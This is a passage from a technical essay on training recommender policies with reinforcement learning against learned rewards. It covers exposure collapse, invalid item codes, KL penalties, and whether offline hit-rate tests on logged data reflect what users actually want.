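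Knowledge distillation, a still gentler method, worked about as well as GBPO. It trains the policy to match DIN's distribution over a set of candidates. Training has a natural end point because, once the policy matches that distribution, raising the probability of its top-ranked items further does not improve the objective. In single runs, distillation did not collapse and scored higher than GBPO on six of twelve measures. Its NDCG@10 was 0.0444 on Beauty, 0.0426 on Toys and 0.0259 on Sports.

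These gains are evidence against Chidambaram and colleagues' broad claim that the choice of optimiser can't help, but they don't refute it, because DIN learned from the same kind of recorded choices that NDCG counts as correct. Distilling predicted ratings in a catalogue as sparse as Amazon Books might still make recommendations worse.

### Codes that belong to no item

Negative updates have another side effect that does not depend on errors in the reward. The *OneRec Technical Report* describes a sharp rise in invalid video codes after reinforcement learning began and attributes it to updates on poorly scored videos. JD's engineers saw a smaller rise under GRPO alone.

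When GRPO lowers one code's score, it raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose one valid code has a probability of 0.70, two others have 0.20 and 0.0999, and an invalid code has 0.0001. If training lowers the score of the code at 0.20, the score of the most likely code rises 7,000 times as much as the invalid code's. After many such updates on the less likely valid codes, the most likely code has most of the probability, and the other valid codes are not much likelier than the invalid one. This hardly matters if the system needs one video, but OneRec generates 512 candidates per request, so it has to use many of the less likely codes.

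A perfect reward model would not stop the policy from generating invalid codes. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, so training lowers the probability of some valid items however good they all are. To counter this, OneRec adds a separate reward for valid codes. The TIGER runs and those of Li and colleagues block invalid codes during generation, so this failure could not appear in their results.

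### Random rewards and a stronger penalty

Li and colleagues ran several controls to test whether GRPO itself caused exposure collapse. In one, they replaced the SASRec score of each generated item with a random number from a normal distribution and kept the other settings the same. The number of different items ranked first stayed within 21 of its starting value in all four settings, and HR@10 barely changed.

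GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so random rewards produce advantages about as large as SASRec's. The random-reward control therefore rules out that updates of this size, with these candidates and this many steps, narrow recommendations whatever the reward. The optimiser may still contribute by magnifying a small, consistent error in SASRec's scores, which favour some of the same items step after step. The control doesn't test for this, because random updates point in different directions and largely cancel.

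The result also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Li and colleagues repeated some runs at three rates with atomic IDs. The table gives the number of different items ranked first. Before reinforcement learning, that number was 857 on Beauty and 463 on Sports.

| Learning rate | Beauty, random | Beauty, SASRec | Sports, random | Sports, SASRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000003 | 858 | 776 | 460 | 337 |
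| 0.000003 | 878 | 544 | 459 | 168 |
| 0.00001 | 793 | 482 | 356 | 133 |

At the highest learning rate, SASRec scores removed 71% of the first-ranked items on Sports. Random rewards removed 23%, so part of the narrowing there did not depend on the reward's content. At the lowest learning rate, SASRec scores removed 9% on Beauty and 27% on Sports, both below the 30% threshold for collapse. Lower learning rates clearly reduced the damage over 400 steps, but longer training might have brought it back.

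In another control, Li and colleagues raised the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01. With semantic IDs, the count went from 837 to 847 on Beauty and from 169 to 192 on Sports. With atomic IDs, it changed by one item on each dataset. Choosing 0.001 instead of 0.01 therefore did not cause the narrowing.

This is weak evidence about KL penalties in general, because both coefficients are tiny compared with the rewards. If one item scores a standard deviation higher than another in its group, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds between them by exp(1/β), which is e¹⁰⁰ at β = 0.01 and e¹⁰⁰⁰ at β = 0.001. Either penalty would allow a policy to recommend almost nothing but its top-scoring item. The training runs stopped well before that point, so their length and learning rate limited the policy's movement more than the penalty did. A test at β = 1 would be more informative, because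 the same difference in score would change the odds only by a factor of 2.7.

Changing how GRPO calculates advantages did not help much either. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, left 956 different items ranked first on Beauty and 155 on Sports with semantic IDs. With atomic IDs, its counts were almost the same as GRPO's. GRPO's scaling is therefore less likely to explain why SASRec scores failed in ReRe, at least if the two set-ups behave alike. Li and colleagues also tried using the reward itself as the advantage, and reducing the group from sixteen items to two. Variety still fell in every setting, and accuracy fell more than with standard GRPO.

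Correcting the reward, by contrast, restored much of the lost variety without changing the optimiser. This suggests that exposure collapse comes mainly from the reward. But Li and colleagues tested only one family of optimisers, which did not include PPO, DPO, GBPO or distillation.

### Why SASRec scores did more harm in ReRe

In ReRe, replacing the rule-based reward with SASRec scores reduced NDCG@10 on Industrial by about two-thirds. When Li and colleagues trained on SASRec scores using only semantic IDs, NDCG@10 on Beauty fell from 0.0491 to 0.0473. Both teams used GRPO with the same group size, KL coefficient and language model size.

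The starting checkpoints differed. Li and colleagues began with a policy that imitation had already made accurate, so a short run could leave most of that accuracy intact. Tan and colleagues apparently skipped that stage, so their policy had to learn everything about the catalogue from the reward. The starting point can't be the whole explanation, though, because Kong and colleagues started from an imitation-trained policy and still saw a marked loss.

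The learning rates differed even more. Tan and colleagues used 0.00001, about 33 times the 0.0000003 that Li and colleagues used for SASRec scores with semantic IDs. In the three-rate comparison, a rate of 0.00001 narrowed the recommendations much more, but the comparison covers only their variety, not their accuracy.

ReRe also trained for longer, covering about 72,500 histories in two passes through the Industrial data, compared with 25,600 in the other study's 400 steps of 64 prompts. Tan and colleagues let the reference policy follow the trained one, which weakened an already light penalty. The policies generated product titles in one study and item codes in the other, and the products also differed.

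Any of these differences could explain the gap, and neither study isolates them. The data or the scorer must matter, because Li and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of steps on Sports with semantic IDs, where NDCG@10 fell by 19%. Testing two starting points, two learning rates and two training lengths would take eight runs per dataset and would show which of the three factors matters most.

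### Accuracy at the same distance

Plotting accuracy against the KL divergence from the reference policy would compare optimisers more fairly than testing them after a fixed number of steps, because one may move the policy much further than another in the same number of steps. Researchers would give PPO, GRPO, GBPO and DPO the same imitation-trained policy and the same frozen reward model, which would label the pairs for DPO. At each of many checkpoints, they would measure the learned reward, HR@10, the number of different items recommended and the divergence. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues drew similar curves for DPO and its relatives in language models, but the recommender papers plot accuracy against training time.

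In a small catalogue with atomic IDs, researchers could add a curve without any training. The policy gives every item's probability in one pass, and SASRec can score every item too. Researchers could therefore calculate the exact solution q for each test user, at many values of β, by ranking items on log π₀(a) + r(a)/β. For Beauty, this takes about 123 million scores, a modest computation. No policy can achieve a higher learned reward at the same divergence, so the curve shows how the reward model affects accuracy when optimisation is exact.

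If the exact solution's accuracy fell as the divergence grew, the reward would be at fault, and a better optimiser could at most help engineers stop in time. If the exact solution's accuracy kept rising while GRPO's fell, the optimiser would be at fault and the reward would be worth keeping. A trained policy might do better than the exact solution, because a network shared by all users can smooth out some of the reward model's random errors. A run with random rewards would show how much accuracy a policy loses just by moving away from its starting point.

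## Does accuracy on logged data measure what users want?

The offline experiments judge a policy by whether it predicts the user's next recorded choice. Suppose a film service offers 50 films that a user would love but hasn't seen. She watches one of them next, and the test counts only that film as correct. A policy that recommends ten of the other 49 scores zero for her, the same as a policy that recommends ten films she would hate.

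Averaged over many such users, the first policy's ten loved films would have an HR@10 of 10/50, or 0.20, if each user were equally likely to come across any of the 50 films. That is below the 0.2405 that plain imitation reached on MovieLens 1M in tests by Chidambaram and colleagues. Some films are much easier to come across than others, and imitation learns which ones, so it could score higher than a recommender that never made a bad suggestion.

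### Exposure and hits

A user can choose only items she encounters. Let e(a) be the probability that she encounters item a, and c(a) the probability that she chooses it if she encounters it. The probability that item a is the test case is then proportional to e(a) · c(a), so a policy maximises its hit rate by ranking items by e(a) · c(a).

Suppose the old system shows a user a famous film on 90% of her visits and an obscure one on 2%. She chooses the famous film 30% of the times she sees it and the obscure one 40% of the times. She therefore chooses the famous film on 27% of all visits and the obscure one on 0.8%, so a policy that recommends the famous film gets about 34 times as many hits in the logged data, although she likes the obscure film better. Any policy that resembles the old system benefits in the same way.

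The exact-match reward is given with the same probability, e(a) · c(a), so training on it teaches the policy the same bias that raises its test score. A reward model that had learned c(a) perfectly would score lower on this test than the exact-match rule.

Researchers can measure the effect of exposure if they know what users think of every item. *KuaiRec* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) comes close to this for 1,411 Kuaishou users and 3,327 videos. Over 15 days, the researchers inserted the videos each user had not yet watched into that user's feed, until they had feedback on 99.6% of all user-video pairs. The feedback is watch time rather than a rating, and they count a video as liked if the user watched it for more than twice its length, because likes were too rare to use.

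The researchers then hid part of this matrix to imitate ordinary logs and compared eight recommenders, four of which can ask the user questions before suggesting videos. A simple method that always recommends the videos most people liked did well when the imitation log was sparse and over-represented those videos, but did worse as the log filled up. When each test had one right answer and exposure was random, the eight methods ranked the same at every density. With several right answers, which is closer to real use, the ranking changed with density even under random exposure. Filling the gaps with a model's estimates helped only in some cases.

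Bonner and Vasile (2017) argue in *Causal Embeddings for Recommendation* that a recommendation should change what people do, while next-item tests reward predictions of what people would have done anyway. This objection would apply even if users saw every item. Suppose a shopper has a 90% chance of buying her usual coffee this month, or 91% if the shop recommends it. Recommending a coffee grinder raises her chance of buying one from 1% to 6%. Recommending the grinder will produce five times as many extra sales, even though recommending coffee will produce far more hits on a next-item test.

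### Could unseen good items explain the falls?

One could argue that the PPO and DPO policies found good items that users had not yet come across. This table compares the policies' hit rates with those of ten random items. The last two columns show how many items each user would have to love for a list of only those items to score as low as the policy's list. They assume, as in the 50-film example, that users are equally likely to come across any item they would love.

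| Dataset | Random HR@10 | DPO | PPO | Imitation | Loved items needed, DPO | Loved items needed, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 0.0027 | 0.0163 | 0.0673 | 0.2405 | 613 | 149 |
| MovieLens 20M | 0.0004 | 0.0372 | 0.2141 | 0.3035 | 269 | 47 |
| Amazon Books | 0.00001 | 0.0019 | 0.0184 | 0.0589 | about 5,300 | 543 |

On MovieLens 1M, DPO scores six times the chance level and imitation scores 89 times. But a user could conceivably love 613 films. About a quarter of the hidden films passed the 4.5-star filter, and a quarter of the catalogue is about 940 films. That surely overestimates how many films a user would love, since people tend to pick films they expect to like, but it means arithmetic alone cannot rule out the defence.

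It is implausible that the policy is finding unseen films that users would love, because nearly every recommendation would have to be such a film. If a user loves 613 of 3,706 films, ten random picks would contain one or two of them on average. Getting close to ten would require knowing the user's taste in unseen films very well, and the reward model on this dataset predicted ratings hardly better than a constant did. DPO also lowered the average predicted rating, so the reward model's predictions don't support this explanation either. On Amazon Books, the loved books would be under 1% of the catalogue, and the policy would have to find them almost every time from about 14 interactions per user.

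Scoring six times the chance score is a weak result, because showing every user the same list scored ten times chance in the Amazon Beauty data that Li and colleagues used.

The largest falls therefore probably reflect much worse recommendations. The hit rate does not measure how much worse, since a policy that loses 93% of its hits has not necessarily lost 93% of its good recommendations. Smaller falls are harder to interpret. For example, NDCG@10 dropped 34% after PPO on MovieLens 20M, while the learned reward barely changed.

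### Checking the logs against fuller feedback

Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) provide the most direct evidence on this question in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*. They ranked conventional recommenders twice, once with an ordinary test on logged data and once with much fuller feedback from users, and checked whether the two rankings agreed. They varied the list length, the items each recommender could choose from and the rating that counted as a success.

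Their measure of agreement is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of recommenders that the two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

For films, the fuller feedback came from 51 MovieLens users, who said how interested they were in watching each film in a pool recommended by several algorithms. The researchers compared 97 versions of their recommenders. When the aim was to put very interesting films in a list of ten, the best logged test reached a τ of 0.29, meaning it ordered about 65% of pairs of versions correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance. For lists of a hundred films, the best τ was 0.43.

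The errors matter for learned rewards because every logged test underrated the recommender that did best on stated interest, a version of BiasedSVD. BiasedSVD predicts ratings and recommends the films with the highest predictions, so it is in effect a reward model with no separate policy. Its NDCG@10 on stated interest was 0.323, against 0.242 for the best version of fsSLIM, a model of which items go together. In the logged test that agreed best with stated interest, BiasedSVD scored 0.177 and came 40th, while fsSLIM scored 0.267 and came first. No logged test ranked this version of BiasedSVD higher than 23rd.

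A recommender that users found a third more interesting scored a third lower on the logged data. PPO's NDCG on MovieLens 20M fell by about as much, although the two studies measure NDCG differently. A drop of that size could be an artefact of the test, or it could equally mean that the recommendations were worse. The user evidence can't settle which, because it comes from 51 people who said what they would like to watch before watching it.

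Parajuli and colleagues trained 123 versions of their recommenders on the larger, sparser part of the KuaiRec dataset, which covers 7,176 users and 10,728 videos, and checked them against the nearly complete part. When ranking the versions, every logged test disagreed with the fuller feedback more often than it agreed, with τ between −0.17 and −0.59. BiasedSVD had the best score on videos that users watched at least twice through, an NDCG@10 of 0.672, but scored almost zero in a typical logged test.

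This result makes it risky to draw conclusions from the size of a fall alone, but several features of KuaiRec may exaggerate the reversal. The researchers point out that the data are not in time order and that some of their models treated watch ratios as ratings. The way the dataset is split could also contribute, because its creators removed from the larger part every user-video pair that appears in the complete part. For the 1,411 fully observed users, almost none of the complete part's 3,327 videos can appear as hidden items, so a logged test gives almost no credit for recommending them. These users are only a fifth of the total, so the split cannot be the whole explanation.

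The complete part of KuaiRec is also limited, because it has full feedback for only 3,327 videos. A model that predicts ratings can overrate a video that few people have watched, and many such videos may lie outside that set. BiasedSVD's near-zero score on the logs could therefore partly reflect poor recommendations.

A model can also do well on KuaiRec without learning much about individual users. One that uses only user and item averages, and so gives everyone the same ranking, scored 0.654. It may mainly identify videos that nearly everyone replays, some of which may be short.

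### Training on a learned reward and checking the result

None of those recommenders was trained with reinforcement learning. In *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained policies against a reward model, then used KuaiRec to check how long the 1,411 users had actually watched each recommended video. For the reward model, they trained DeepFM, a standard network for predicting responses, on the larger part of the data.

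They compared the raw prediction with a reward that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, and with their own method, DORL, which uses

r̂(s, a) − λ₁ · U(s, a) + λ₂ · E(s)

Here r̂ is the average prediction of several reward models and U is the largest variance that any of them predicts. E(s) is higher when earlier systems' recommendations after similar histories were more varied. It depends only on the history, so it affects a choice through the histories that choice leads to.

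In this table, watch ratio is viewing time divided by the video's length. The last column is the share of recommendations from the categories that dominated the training data.

| Policy | Watch ratio per video | Videos per session | Total watch ratio | Dominant categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the reward model's top choice | 0.828 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 82% |
| Trained on the raw prediction | 0.770 | 15.6 | 12.0 | 36% |
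| With the uncertainty penalty | 0.892 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 48% |
| DORL | 0.767 | 26.7 | 20.5 | 38% |

The uncertainty penalty raised the true watch ratio by 16%, which is good evidence for correcting a learned reward instead of dropping it. But the penalty also pushed recommendations towards the dominant categories. This is the danger with pessimistic rewards that Jeunen and Goethals' small simulations could not test.

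The session lengths deserve less weight because the researchers assumed that a user leaves when a new recommendation repeats the category of a recent one, which few real users would do. They also capped sessions at 30 videos. DORL's large lead in total watch ratio comes entirely from longer sessions, since its watch ratio per video was no better than that of the raw prediction.

The team repeated the experiment on KuaiRand, another Kuaishou dataset, in which 27,285 users received about 1.2 million randomly chosen videos among their usual recommendations. Random exposure removes the old system's bias, and two older datasets use it too. In Yahoo, 5,400 users each rated ten random songs, and in Coat, 290 users each rated sixteen random coats. But each user still sees very few of the items. In KuaiRand, the random recommendations cover about 0.6% of all user-video pairs.

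To use KuaiRand as a simulator, researchers have to fill in the other 99% with a model. In a typical arrangement, *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) uses five DeepFM models to supply the reward in training and a matrix-factorisation model to supply it in testing. The paper states that the scores are surrogates for user feedback. A policy that scores well has exploited the first model in ways that the second also rewards, and the two may share errors.

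On KuaiRand, the uncertainty penalty made almost no difference, with 0.437 clicks per video against 0.431 for the raw prediction. *Reward Balancing Revisited* (2025) reports higher cumulative rewards than earlier methods on Coat, Yahoo and KuaiRand, using a reward that accounts for both uncertainty and diversity. That supports balancing the two, but cumulative reward depends on how long a simulated user stays as well as how much the user likes each item.

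### Reweighting and simulation

Inverse propensity scoring, the correction for how often the old system displayed each item, can also evaluate a new policy π. The estimate of its value is

(1/n) · Σ rᵢ · π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where rᵢ is the recorded reward and π₀ the old policy. The average is right in theory but can be useless for a large catalogue.

*Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a system chooses among a million and one adverts. For users of one type, it shows the advert it ranks highest 99% of the time and one of the others at random 1% of the time. After a million displays, it has shown about 10,000 of the other adverts, most of them once. If each has a click rate of 1%, around 100 of them will have received a click.

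The old system displayed each of those adverts with a probability of one in a hundred million. Weighting a single click by the inverse of that probability and averaging over a million displays gives an estimate of 100 clicks per display, a click rate of 10,000%. Engineers can cap the weights to avoid impossible figures, but the cap then determines whether an advert with one click from one display ranks above the current favourite. The DORL experiments show similar instability. Training on a reward model fitted to reweighted data worked about as well as training on the raw prediction on KuaiRec but halved the clicks per video on KuaiRand, which the researchers attribute to the method's high variance.

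Aouali and colleagues recommend simulation instead. They cite three earlier studies in which offline accuracy was a poor guide to live results, and argue that a simulator at least measures the response to a recommendation. Engineers can run a learning method in many simulated environments to see whether it works despite noise and bias, as Jeunen and Goethals did with their pessimistic rule. Alternatively, engineers can build a simulator from real data and deploy whichever policy does best in it.

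Simulators in which researchers set the users' true preferences are well suited to studying over-optimisation, because the researchers can compare those preferences with the learned reward at every step. They cannot use these simulators to measure how often real reward models fail. A simulator fitted to past behaviour is itself a reward model, so using one brings back the problem of over-optimisation, because a policy that searches for its highest scores will find its errors.

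A live test avoids these difficulties because real users respond to the new policy's own recommendations. But the test records the same kinds of behaviour as the logs. Kuaishou's main measures did not reveal that OneRec was showing more videos from content farms.

### Behaviour and preference

All of these tests except the ratings and the MovieLens survey treat choosing, watching or clicking as a sign of preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how this assumption can mislead even a company whose only aim is to make its users happy. In their model, a user has an impulsive side, which takes the next item without thinking, and a reflective side, which considers whether the time is worth it. The company observes only how long people stay.

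In a simplified model, a user opens a video app for one clip, which is worth 4 to her. Later clips are worth nothing, and every clip takes time she values at 1. After each clip, she watches another on impulse with probability p, and otherwise she stops to think and closes the app. She watches 1/(1 − p) clips on average, so the average value of a visit is 4 − 1/(1 − p), which falls as p rises.

| p | Clips per visit | Value of the visit |
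|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | −1.0 |

A service that makes its clips harder to resist will see longer visits in each successive live test, while the user gets less out of them. Past p = 0.75, a visit has negative value for her and, on reflection, she deletes the app. The full model also produces long sessions with little benefit to the user, and rising engagement that ends when people suddenly quit.

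Engagement can also rise because the recommendations improve. If the service finds a second clip worth 4 to her and p is zero, she chooses to watch both clips and the visit is worth 6. At p = 0.5 she also watches two clips on average, but the visit is worth 2. Whether more engagement is good for her depends on how the service obtained it, which watch time doesn't show.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) looked for such a gap on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected tweets for 806 users, some that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had selected and some that a chronological feed would have shown. The participants said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

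Overall, participants slightly preferred the tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking to those in the chronological feed, but they did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Of those political tweets, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of political tweets in the chronological feed. Engagement was therefore a usable guide to what these users wanted overall, but a poor one for political tweets.

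The researchers also ranked the tweets by what participants said they wanted. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may have reinforced echo chambers, because participants were less keen on tweets from the other side.

### Rewards built from surveys

Developers who distrust engagement as a measure can ask users whether they were satisfied and train the recommender on the answers. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe such a system at Google in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender System*. Users answer surveys about a tiny fraction of what they consume. A second network learns from these answers to predict users' satisfaction with everything else they consumed, and its predictions form part of the reward used to train the recommender by reinforcement learning. The researchers report promising results from live experiments on a large commercial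 platform.

The predicted satisfaction is a learned reward, so using it to correct mismeasured preferences reintroduces the risk of over-optimisation. The design limits that risk because the network only predicts missing survey answers about items that people consumed. It never scores items that a user has not encountered, which is where the reward models in the PPO and DPO experiments extrapolated most. Its errors can still matter if people who answer surveys differ from those who ignore them.

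There is a reasonable case for keeping engagement as the main measure. Every user supplies it constantly, while explicit feedback such as likes is scarce, as KuaiRec reports. Engagement also requires users to give up time they could spend elsewhere. Survey answers may describe the people users would like to be, who watch documentaries and never look at gossip, and a service that followed those answers literally could bore its users.

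Some of the problems with engagement also come from measuring it over too short a period. Gao, Zhang and colleagues used logs from a video service and a music service to study how likely users were to return the next day. They grouped users by activity, because heavy users tend both to have more repetitive viewing or listening and to return more often. In nearly every group, users with more repetitive viewing or listening were less likely to come back. This is only a correlation, but next-day return seems to reflect dissatisfaction that the day's watch time does not. It would not help with the user in the clip example, who keeps coming back until the visits have negative value.

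### Telling over-optimisation from mismeasurement

Researchers could start with KuaiRec, without recruiting new users. They would hide most of its complete matrix to create an artificial log in which popular videos appear more often. In the version that the dataset's creators used, the chance of displaying the k-th most popular video is proportional to 1/√k, so the most popular of the 3,327 videos appears about 58 times as often as the least popular. They would train a reward model on this log and a policy to imitate it, then optimise the policy against the reward model at several KL coefficients.

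At each checkpoint, researchers would record the learned reward, the hit rate (HR@10) on the artificial log, and how long users watched the recommended videos. If the learned reward rose while both of the others fell, the policy would be over-optimised. If only the hit rate fell, the hit rate would be misleading, because users would be watching the new recommendations for at least as long as before. Repeating the experiment with random exposure would show how much of the disagreement between the measures comes from the old system's choices.

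This would still use watching as the measure of success. A second stage would need volunteers on a live service. Each would receive a mix of unlabelled recommendations from the imitating policy and the optimised one. They would rate each video after watching it, and say a day later whether it had been worth their time. With one rating per person for each policy and a standard deviation of one star, about 400 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 stars. Fewer would be needed if each person's two ratings were positively correlated.

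If people watched the optimised recommendations for longer but rated them lower, the policy would have over-optimised watch time itself. Neither a more accurate reward model nor training on recorded watch times would fix that, because both would still treat watch time as a measure of what users want.
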